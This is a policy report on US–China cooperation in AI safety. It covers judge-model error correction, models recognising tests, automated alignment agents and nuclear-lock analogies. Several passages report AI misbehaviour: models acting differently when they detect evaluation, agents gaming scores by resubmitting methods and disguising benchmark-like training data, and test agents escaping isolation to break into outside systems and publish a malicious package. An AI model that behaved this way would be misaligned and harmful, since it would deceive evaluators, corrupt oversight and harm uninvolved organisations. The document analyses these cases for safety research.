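Chinese institutions evaluate models too. CAICT, the institute under the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark for AI models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of a broad set of risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and placed none in the red.

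The laboratory's results reportedly resemble Anthropic's. If they do, that is a reason to hope the two countries could agree on what a test shows. But similar results are strong evidence only when the tests are independent, and laboratories that use the same public benchmarks and similar judge models could easily make the same mistakes.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Some of a judge's mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive. People have already checked this judge on other transcripts and found that its sensitivity, the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, is 0.90, and its specificity, the share of honest transcripts it does not flag, is 0.95.

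The flagged transcripts are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is about 3.5 per cent. About 35 of the 1,000 transcripts are therefore deceptive. The judge correctly flags 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 965 honest ones. As with the software scanner, false alarms outnumber real cases, and here they make the raw rate more than twice the true one.

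*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues note that researchers still usually report the raw figure. That figure is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. Safety testers mostly look for rare behaviour, so uncorrected figures will tend to make models look worse than they are.

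The correction depends heavily on specificity. If the judge's specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall to zero, because false alarms would account for all 80 flags. At 0.97, the estimate would be 5.7 per cent. A laboratory therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy carefully, which means paying people to label transcripts.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the remaining uncertainty. If people had measured the judge's accuracy on 200 honest transcripts and 50 deceptive ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 7 per cent, so the laboratory could not rule out that the model never deceives anyone. With 2,000 honest transcripts, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 6.1 per cent. Labelling more deceptive transcripts would help much less, because when a behaviour is this rare, most of the uncertainty comes from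 false alarms.

Comparing two models is harder, because a judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. Suppose model A deceives users in 5 per cent of conversations and model B in 3 per cent. The judge catches 90 per cent of the deception in both, but it wrongly flags 5 per cent of A's honest transcripts and 10 per cent of B's, perhaps because B writes in an unfamiliar style. In total, it therefore flags 9.25 per cent of A's transcripts and 12.4 per cent of B's. A researcher who measured the judge's accuracy on A and used those figures to correct both totals would estimate deception rates of 5 per cent for A and 8.7 per cent for B, and would wrongly conclude that B deceives users more often.

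In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this with real data. He used models as judges to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. He scored each judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09, little better than guessing, when grading Google's Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, the judge's two scores were much closer.

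An AI judge that people have checked only on American models could be less accurate on Chinese ones, and the error might favour either side. The remedy is to have people label transcripts from every model being compared.

### Judges that favour their own kind

Judge models may also rate related models too leniently. In Anthropic's first Petri tests, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its ratings of other developers' models were largely similar to theirs. Anthropic called the evidence for such bias slight.

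Later evidence is stronger, at least in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) found that all eight judges it tested ranked their own model's answers to specialist medical questions higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names would not have removed it.

Some apparent favouritism is justified. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate justified preference from bias. The medical study partly avoids this problem by using other judges' rankings of the same answers as its standard. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used judges from the same families as some of the models it tested and found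 no strong sign of bias towards them.

If people label enough transcripts from each model, they can measure this leniency as lower sensitivity and correct for it. An easier precaution is to use a panel of judges from different developers, as Anthropic did, but this only helps if the judges make different mistakes.

### Mistakes that models share

Suppose three judges each miss 10 per cent of lies. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one lie in a thousand. If they all miss the same lies, all three will miss one in ten, and their unanimous verdict will be no more reliable than one judge's.

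Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer did so more often, as did models that were more accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. This is a problem for automated evaluation, because developers will rely on judges most when models are too capable for people to check easily.

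*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how shared errors affect panels of judges. These errors made the panels' agreement look like stronger evidence than it was and changed some of the conclusions. Replacing the judges with more accurate ones did not necessarily make their errors more independent.

A mistake that the judge shares with the target is even harder to catch. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the target will repeat it and the judge will not flag it. A human labeller would catch it only if they knew the claim was false. The correction formula treats human labels as the truth, so it cannot correct an error that the labellers also miss.

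### Models that notice the test

Even a perfect judge can only score what the target did in the test. If the target detects the test, it may behave differently with real users.

Petri's early scenarios contained plenty of clues that they were tests. Some messages were dated before the target's training data ended, so they could not have come from a live conversation. The auditor also imitated human users unconvincingly. Anthropic compared the auditor's messages with real ones and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did.

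For the 2026 version, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added another model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back the implausible ones. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But the more natural scenarios placed opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation, among routine material, and some targets failed to notice them. Those targets got the same score as targets that noticed the opportunities and resisted them.

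A later version can run the target inside the software real users would use, with its real instructions. That should remove more of the clues, but some scenarios will always look odd because testers have to offer a model unusual power to find out what it would do with it.

It isn't clear how much models change their behavior when they notice they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), co-written by staff at the UK's technology department, explains that noticing a test could distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects testers to be watching, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting experiments. In one, researchers added or removed a model's remarks about being tested, which changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the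 same kind of change had little or no effect on the answers of several openly available models.

These experiments examine what models write, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 remarked that it was being tested. The true rate of recognition could be higher. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

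Researchers have also tried changing a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as it would with real users. This worked on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often do not have.

### Using AI to fix what the tests find

Once models can score bad behaviour automatically, other models can try to reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this in August on ten problems, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

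For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code. If another model found no rule-breaking in the code, the agent trained a small target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

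The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, if training raised a benchmark score from 0.40 to 0.70, it closed half of the remaining 0.60. The researchers multiplied these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the target noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

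According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the target's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri conversations, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods developed against only one did not carry over well to other tests.

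The comparison with people is less straightforward. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for six people's proposals. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

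Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Overall, the study is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas than people. However, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

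The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents tried to disguise training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but the researchers relied on a model to detect it and acknowledge that an agent that put more effort into cheating could be harder to catch.

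In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Petri provided both the target and the final score, so some of the improvement may be specific to Petri.

All of this depends on having a reasonable way to measure the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on questions where people cannot easily recognise a good answer, automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such questions.

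The study is also relevant to cooperation between the United States and China. For three of the ten problems, the target was a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and in longer runs the agents improved larger models from Alibaba and Zhipu. American researchers could make Chinese models safer without asking either government because the Chinese companies had published the models for anyone to download. The researchers have also published their code, so Chinese developers can do the same.

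### When agents under test attack real systems

A Petri scenario is mostly fictional, so a target that misbehaves in it usually harms nobody. Tests of hacking ability are riskier because the agent needs working tools and computers to attack, and the testers rely on isolation to keep it from reaching other people's computers. In 2026 that isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

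Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests since April. The company had set up the tests incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

These organisations had not agreed to take part in any test, and the victims could as easily have been abroad. Programmers everywhere download packages from the same public collections, so a package that a model uploads during a test in California could run on a computer in Shenzhen. Anyone who found it there would see an intrusion from the United States and could not easily tell that it was an accident.

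## When both rivals gain from safety

An accident like that would benefit neither country. Supporters of talks on AI safety often argue from such cases that if both sides lose from an accident, both gain by preventing it, however hard they compete elsewhere. That is true of some accidents and some safety methods. But a government may reject a benefit because its rival would gain more, so the case for cooperation has to hold for governments that think this way too.

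### Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed-motive situations

In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Poker is zero-sum because players can only win what others lose. A dispute over an island that only one country can own is also zero-sum. In a positive-sum situation, the gains add up to more than the losses, so both sides can benefit, as they usually do from trade. The Open University's free course *China and the USA* also covers negative-sum situations, in which the losses are larger than the gains. Wars are often negative-sum, and even the winner may end up worse off.

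A positive-sum deal can still leave one country worse off. If one country gains 10 and another loses 2, the total gain is 8, but the second country has no reason to sign unless the first offers it something worth more than 2.

Most negotiations are mixed-motive, meaning that both sides want an agreement but disagree about which one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each would like more than half, but would rather take half than get nothing. He argues that they could settle on equal shares without speaking, because each would expect the other to think of that split.

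American and Chinese negotiators would be in a mixed-motive situation if both governments wanted a fast way to report flaws in AI software but each wanted its own agency to hear about them first.

### Why a state might refuse a good deal

A state's absolute gain is how much better off it is than it would otherwise have been. Its relative gain is how much it gains compared with its rival. If an agreement adds 3 per cent to one country's economy and 5 per cent to another's, both have gained in absolute terms, but the first has lost in relative terms.

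Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s over which kind of gain matters more to governments. Liberal institutionalists thought that states mainly pursue absolute gains and that treaties and international bodies can help them cooperate. Realists replied that the world has no government to enforce promises or protect the weak, a condition they call anarchy. They argued that a state that helps a partner grow stronger may later have to defend itself against it.

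In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco made the realist case that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large. The state may only want to avoid falling behind and need not be aggressive.

### A worked example

Suppose two rival states, A and B, use the same software library, and an AI system finds a flaw in it. Fixing the flaw is worth 5 to A and 3 to B. All the numbers in this example are invented to show the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

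Suppose each state also minds the other's gain, so it values an outcome at its own gain minus k times its rival's gain, where k measures how much it minds. If k is 0, the state ignores its rival's gain. If k is 0.5, it counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of half a unit.

A values the fix at 5 − 3k, and B values it at 3 − 5k. Each state accepts the fix if that value is above zero, so A accepts if k is below about 1.67, and B accepts only if k is below 0.6. Both have to agree, so the fix goes ahead only if k is below 0.6.

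B blocks the deal because it gains less. A might get B to accept by giving it something worth 1, perhaps by paying for some of the repair work. Each state would then gain 4, and both would accept at any k below 1.

At k = 1, each state minds its rival's gain exactly as much as it values its own. The two values therefore always add up to zero, even for something that would benefit both states, so no bargain can help. A would value the original fix at 2, for example, and B would value it at −2.

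A state may also have a use for the flaw. Suppose A had been keeping it secret to spy on third countries, and losing that ability reduces A's gain from the fix by 4, from 5 to 1. A now values the fix at 1 − 3k and accepts only if k is below one third. B would accept at any k below 3, because its rival now gains so little. B doesn't know what A would be giving up, so it might see A's refusal as pure hostility.

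The table shows how the values change with k.

| k | A's value | B's value | A's value if it was using the flaw | B's value if A was using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Grieco's own formula multiplies k by the gap between the two gains instead of by the rival's whole gain. In the original example, B would value the fix at 3 − k(5 − 3) and accept if k were below 1.5. Any k below 1 in the earlier formula has an equivalent in Grieco's that leads to the same decisions, so 0.6 in the earlier formula corresponds to 1.5 in his. A k of 1 or more in the earlier formula has no equivalent in Grieco's. Under his formula, A would never refuse the fix, because it gains more than B, but under the earlier one, A refuses once k passes about 1.67.

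Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula is more favourable to cooperation than his description of it. He took a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to its partner, with k, the weight on the partner's extra gain, set at 0.7. By Grieco's description, the first state should refuse because its partner gains more. By his formula, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the first state, so it should accept. A government that worries about relative gains can therefore accept a deal that favours its rival, if it doesn't give those gains too much weight.

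Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected what would happen without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance. Likewise, if criminals were about to exploit the software flaw in both countries, the fix might be worth 5 more to each, making it worth 10 to A and 8 to B. Both would then accept at any k below 0.8 instead of 0.6. A common threat makes cooperation easier even if the two governments trust each other no more than before.

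### What makes a state mind its rival's gains

The example shows what follows from a given k, but not what k is for the United States or China. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the simple games that scholars use to show the benefits of cooperation. Such a game can show that these benefits exist in the long run, but it cannot refute a realist who says states care about something the game leaves out.

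Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, offered a way past this problem. In his model, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on the constraints it faces, whereas other scholars had traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. For example, a state has more reason to mind a rival's gain if the rival could use it in a war.

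If Powell is right, k is not a fixed feature of a government, so the same officials could have a low k on one subject and a high k on another. An American official might not mind if a Chinese hospital repaired its appointment system, but might mind a great deal if a Chinese laboratory learned to make military drones more reliable. Negotiators can therefore look for subjects where k is likely to be low, without first improving the whole relationship.

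Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. A state that refuses to cooperate with one rival may fall behind several others that do. The United States and China are far enough ahead in AI that each measures itself mainly against the other, which is close to Snidal's two-state case. Software security involves many more countries, as well as criminals who attack all of them, so concern for relative gains should matter less there.

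Snidal added that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Publishing a patch is usually not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither government can take back a public patch or stop the other from using it. Exchanging confidential test results is closer to one, since each side may be tempted to read the other's results while holding back its own worst ones.

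Realists did not accept these conclusions. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid answering the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains.

It is also hard to know how well any of this applies to AI. According to *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, a 1996 article, the debate concentrated on economic relations, and its main test case was the European Union. Most EU members are military allies, so they probably worry less about one another's gains than the United States and China do. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that two rivals would cooperate.

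Lieshout argued that the more unequal states are in strength, the less they care about gaps in their gains. If so, the United States and China should care more about such gaps now than when one was far ahead. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) reported that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones within months, and that the gap had narrowed. As China catches up, American officials have more reason to ask whether a particular exchange would help China draw level.

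### Accidents and misuse cross borders

The argument that both rivals benefit from using AI for safety has four premises. Accidents and misuse cross borders, so each side gains when the other prevents them. Rivals run the same code, so fixing a flaw in it helps both. A country can still use a safety method after sharing it. Sharing the method does not help the rival compete.

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an article on the Tsinghua CISS website, Xiao (2026) argues for the first of these. Xiao's examples of dangers that can spread from one country to the rest of the world include cyberattacks and biological research using AI. Another is that a government may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and respond accordingly. The intrusions during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show how such a mistake could start.

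Brundage and Werner also warn that as the two countries advance AI, it becomes easier for others outside both governments to reproduce the countries' systems, and someone could use one to design a new pathogen. They think preventing such misuse altogether would be difficult, but more feasible if the two countries worked together.

A sceptic could reply that most failures do much more damage at home than abroad. If a Chinese chatbot gives its users bad medical advice, most of the victims are in China, and an American competitor may even win some of its customers. Suppose preventing a failure in B is worth 10 to B but only 2 to A. By the earlier formula, A would help only if k were below 0.2, so the harm that crosses the border is too small to persuade a government that cares much about its position.

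The premise is stronger for the worst accidents. If an engineered disease that began in B would harm B by 10 and A by 9, A would help to prevent it at any k below 0.9. Self-spreading malware and a military crisis that began by mistake would probably also hurt both countries badly. Governments that want to cooperate have the best reason to start with dangers like these. But such dangers are rare and hard to study, and neither side can be sure how much a given safety method would reduce them.

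### Rivals run the same code

Programmers in both countries can download the same open-source software, and companies build it into their products, so a flaw in curl or Linux can expose banks in both Shanghai and Chicago. Some AI models can also be downloaded in both countries. American researchers have used and retrained models from Alibaba and Zhipu, so they have an interest in how safe those models are.

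Brundage and Werner list patching open-source code at scale among the things Washington could do to serve both its own interests and the world's. They say it would reassure other countries by showing that American leadership in AI can benefit everyone. They do not estimate how much code the two countries share, and the amount probably varies widely between systems. A web server may consist mostly of public code, while a laboratory's most valuable training software is probably private. Both governments are also trying to rely less on each other's technology, which could reduce the overlap over time.

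Even if two countries run the same code, they may not benefit equally from a fix. One may use a library in power stations and the other only in video players. Attackers also study new patches, so a country whose administrators take months to install one could be in more danger for a while than if nobody had published it. A government that already knows about a flaw may prefer to keep it, as A did in the example.

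The problems these objections raise reduce the gains from a repair, but a repair still seldom leaves the public as a whole worse off. The premise would fail completely only if the two countries stopped sharing even basic tools such as encryption libraries and file formats, which would be expensive for both.

If Americans repair an open-source library, Chinese users can install the repair too, so both countries gain without any agreement between their governments. Talks could still help the two countries avoid duplicating work or agree on when to announce a flaw, but those benefits are smaller than the benefit of the repair itself.

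### A safety method can be shared without using it up

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Patches, training methods and instructions for running a test are all non-rival, so a country can give them to a rival and still have them, which it couldn't do with a barrel of oil.

But some methods work less well when more people know about them. If a developer trains a model on a test's questions and answers, a high score no longer shows what the model can do. Someone who knows exactly how a monitoring system recognises an intruder can try to look like an ordinary user.

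Countries can often avoid this problem by sharing only what does not need to stay secret. Two laboratories can run their tests on the same public software, as users of Inspect already do, while each keeps its own questions private. Neither can check the other's questions, so they lose some of the benefit of sharing, but the tests remain useful.

Putting a method to use also takes people's time, which is limited. Open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and working on a flaw found in Beijing leaves a volunteer less time for one found in Boston. Sharing a scanner with more countries could therefore make the backlog longer, unless those countries also sent people to write and review the patches.

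The owners of a method that could benefit everyone can still keep it to themselves or share it with only a few partners. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for a "club" of technologically advanced states to govern AI, and warns that they could deepen the divide between those states and the rest. Scholars have made the same criticism of the nuclear system. The United States and China could both gain from an arrangement that left most other countries out.

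### Sharing does not help the rival compete

This premise matters most to a government that worries about relative gains, and it is the weakest of the four. RAND points out that many techniques for making AI safer also make it more useful, or can serve quite different aims. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Other safety research can make systems more capable as a side effect.

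Safety can also help a rival without making its models more capable. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster and more dangerously. A general who does not trust an AI system will keep it away from important decisions. If the system becomes more reliable, he may use it in a weapon or a command centre, which makes his army a stronger opponent. RAND also warns that a system could become just safe enough for an army to adopt while still being unreliable enough to start a crisis.

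Better safety could lead to more accidents if it encourages a country to use more AI systems. Suppose a country uses ten systems in dangerous settings, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. On average, that is 0.2 accidents a year. If a new safety method halves the chance to 1 per cent and the country responds by using thirty systems, the average rises to 0.3 accidents a year, even though each system is safer.

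Whether this happens depends on how much use increases. If each system is half as likely to have an accident, the country would have to double the number of systems to lose the safety benefit. Brakes have presumably prevented many more deaths than they have caused by encouraging people to drive fast. In many ordinary uses of AI, wider use is itself a benefit. The worry is most serious for military systems, because a rival counts any increase in their use as a loss, even if there are no accidents.

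Another reply is that China has skilled researchers who would discover most of the same methods anyway, so keeping them secret achieves little. RAND accepts there is some truth in this but thinks a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. The reply also weakens the case for sharing, because sharing a method only makes a difference until Chinese researchers would have found it themselves. If that would take six months, sharing gives them a six-month advantage but also makes the world safer for only six months.

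The United States could also learn from an exchange. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, which American officials had discussed but did not know how best to organise. Learning from China's experience would narrow the gap between the two sides' gains. But these lessons concern rules and procedures, and RAND still considers detailed technical exchanges riskier.

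Brundage and Werner favour cooperation, but they think safety is too closely connected to other AI work for countries to share everything to do with safety while competing on the rest. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general statement, because some safety methods clearly help a rival compete. It may still be true of particular methods, and the history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of which ones.

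### What nuclear locks show

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock on a nuclear weapon. Its guards cannot arm the weapon without a code from a higher authority, so a thief or rebellious officer who gets hold of it cannot simply set it off. During the Cold War, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

Much of the argument for cooperating on AI safety fits this case unusually well, so sharing safety technology with a rival should make sense here if it makes sense anywhere. The danger crossed borders, since a rogue Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The United States could explain its locks to the Soviets and still have just as many. And a lock does not increase a missile's range or a warhead's explosive force.

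Even so, the United States was not willing to share the locks with everyone. RAND reports that American officials were against sharing them with Pakistan partly because they feared that more control over launches would lead it to keep its weapons ready for use at shorter notice, increasing the overall danger. This is the same seatbelts-and-brakes worry, even though the locks do nothing to improve the weapon itself.

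Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union (and later Russia) and with China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, his 2024 study found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. A country may be able to share a simple safety measure by describing it. A more complex one requires experts from both countries to work together closely, and each side then risks revealing sensitive information.

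An American official could advise a Soviet counterpart to put coded locks on nuclear weapons so that guards couldn't use them without the code, and Soviet engineers could design their own. That advice would reveal almost nothing about how either country builds its warheads. But a lock placed deep inside a warhead, so that nobody can bypass it without disabling the weapon, has to suit that warhead's design. Engineers helping to install it would have to learn how the other country's warhead works, and might reveal a good deal about their own. The country receiving the help might also fear that the lock contained a hidden way to disable its weapons.

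Trust affects how much experts will risk sharing. According to RAND's account, which also draws lessons from the history of permissive action links (PALs), earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped them cooperate. A lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

However, Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn, while the United States was far ahead but eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. If RAND is right about the locks, these civil contacts were not enough, possibly because the people who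 make power stations safe are usually not the people who design warheads, and trust among the first group does little to build trust among the second.

Hecker's account also shows that a leading country may welcome an unequal exchange. The United States presumably taught China more than it learned, but still wanted to take part. This fits Lieshout's argument that a large difference in strength makes a state less worried about a partner's gains. The exchange is therefore a less encouraging precedent for AI, where the two countries are much closer in strength.

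Contacts between experts can at least continue after relations between governments worsen. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security. But experts from both countries met for Track II talks in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments opened together ten years earlier.

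The nuclear evidence is limited because Ding had only a few countries to compare, and they differed in many ways besides trust and the complexity of the technology. The comparison with AI also makes cooperation look easier than it is. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but an AI agent that reliably does what it is told is a better product and a better weapon. Sharing a method for controlling AI could therefore help a rival much more than sharing a PAL did.

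Still, Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology helps sort the safety methods in this report. A patch for an open-source library resembles the simplest kind of lock. A Chinese engineer can read, test and install it without learning anything about an American laboratory's models or letting an American see inside a Chinese laboratory. A published test, with the software to run it, is nearly as easy to share.

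Repairing a rival's private model is more like fitting a lock inside its warhead. Ding has considered a "permissive action link for AI", which would presumably stop a powerful system from acting without authorisation. Two governments could discuss that idea in general terms without revealing much. But if the lock had to be part of the model, so that nobody could simply remove it, engineers from one country couldn't help fit it without learning how the other had built and trained the model. Few developers would let even a friendly competitor see that.

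## Whether safety uses are easier to discuss than cyberdefence

A lock inside a warhead is hard to share because it has to fit one particular weapon. Most computer network defences are hard to share for a similar reason, since they have to fit particular systems. Supporters of talks on using AI for safety hope to avoid this problem by choosing subjects that reveal less about either country's own systems. This is harder the closer a subject comes to cyberdefence.

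### Why rivals say little about their defences

Cyberdefence means protecting a state's networks and infrastructure against intrusion. For example, a power company might monitor its control network for intruders, or a tax office might look for flaws in its own software. AI can help with both.

Suppose an American official tells a Chinese counterpart that a grid operator uses AI to compare each engineer's log-ins with that engineer's usual pattern. This also reveals that the operator worries about stolen passwords. A Chinese grid operator could copy the idea, but a Chinese hacker with a stolen password could also avoid detection by logging in only when the engineer normally works.

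Two banks that fear the same criminals can exchange such details because neither expects the other to attack it, but the American and Chinese governments expect intrusions from each other. American officials allege that hackers linked to China have placed malware in transport, power and water networks. According to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, General Timothy Haugh said that one such group, Volt Typhoon, and others wanted ways to disrupt foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China. If he was right, an American who explained how a port protects its cranes might help such hackers disable them.

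Haugh led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, whose staff break into foreign networks and protect American ones. Attack and defence require many of the same skills, so China has equally good reasons to keep quiet about its defences.

### Telling defence from attack

A state can make itself safer in ways that make its neighbours less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that it can lead states with compatible basic aims into competition and even war.

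Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can build a fortress without alarming its neighbours, because a fortress cannot be used to invade them. Tanks can be used for defence or invasion, so the neighbours have to guess which is intended. The situation is most dangerous when states have to guess and attackers have the advantage, because a state that waits to find out may lose the war. It is safest when defenders have the advantage and everyone can see which preparations are defensive.

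A published software patch is close to purely defensive. Anyone can read it and see that it closes a hole, although attackers may use it to target people who have not installed it. An AI system that finds software flaws can serve defence or attack, because its owner can send the list of flaws to maintainers or to hackers. A foreign government cannot tell which the owner will do by looking at the system.

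Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much the skills needed for cyberdefence and for attack now overlap. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic uses to find software flaws, completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

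AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI also saw Mythos Preview find and exploit flaws on its own when testers told it to and gave it access to a network.

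The April tests show that a government with a very good tool for finding flaws probably also has a good tool for attacking networks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* pointed out that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-guarded ministry.

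American officials already reason this way about China. American companies use Mythos Preview to repair their software, but *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says American officials worry that a future Chinese model with similar abilities could carry out cyberattacks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees the same problem from the Chinese side. In remarks that AI Safety in China summarises, she says that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become.

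### What a conversation can give away

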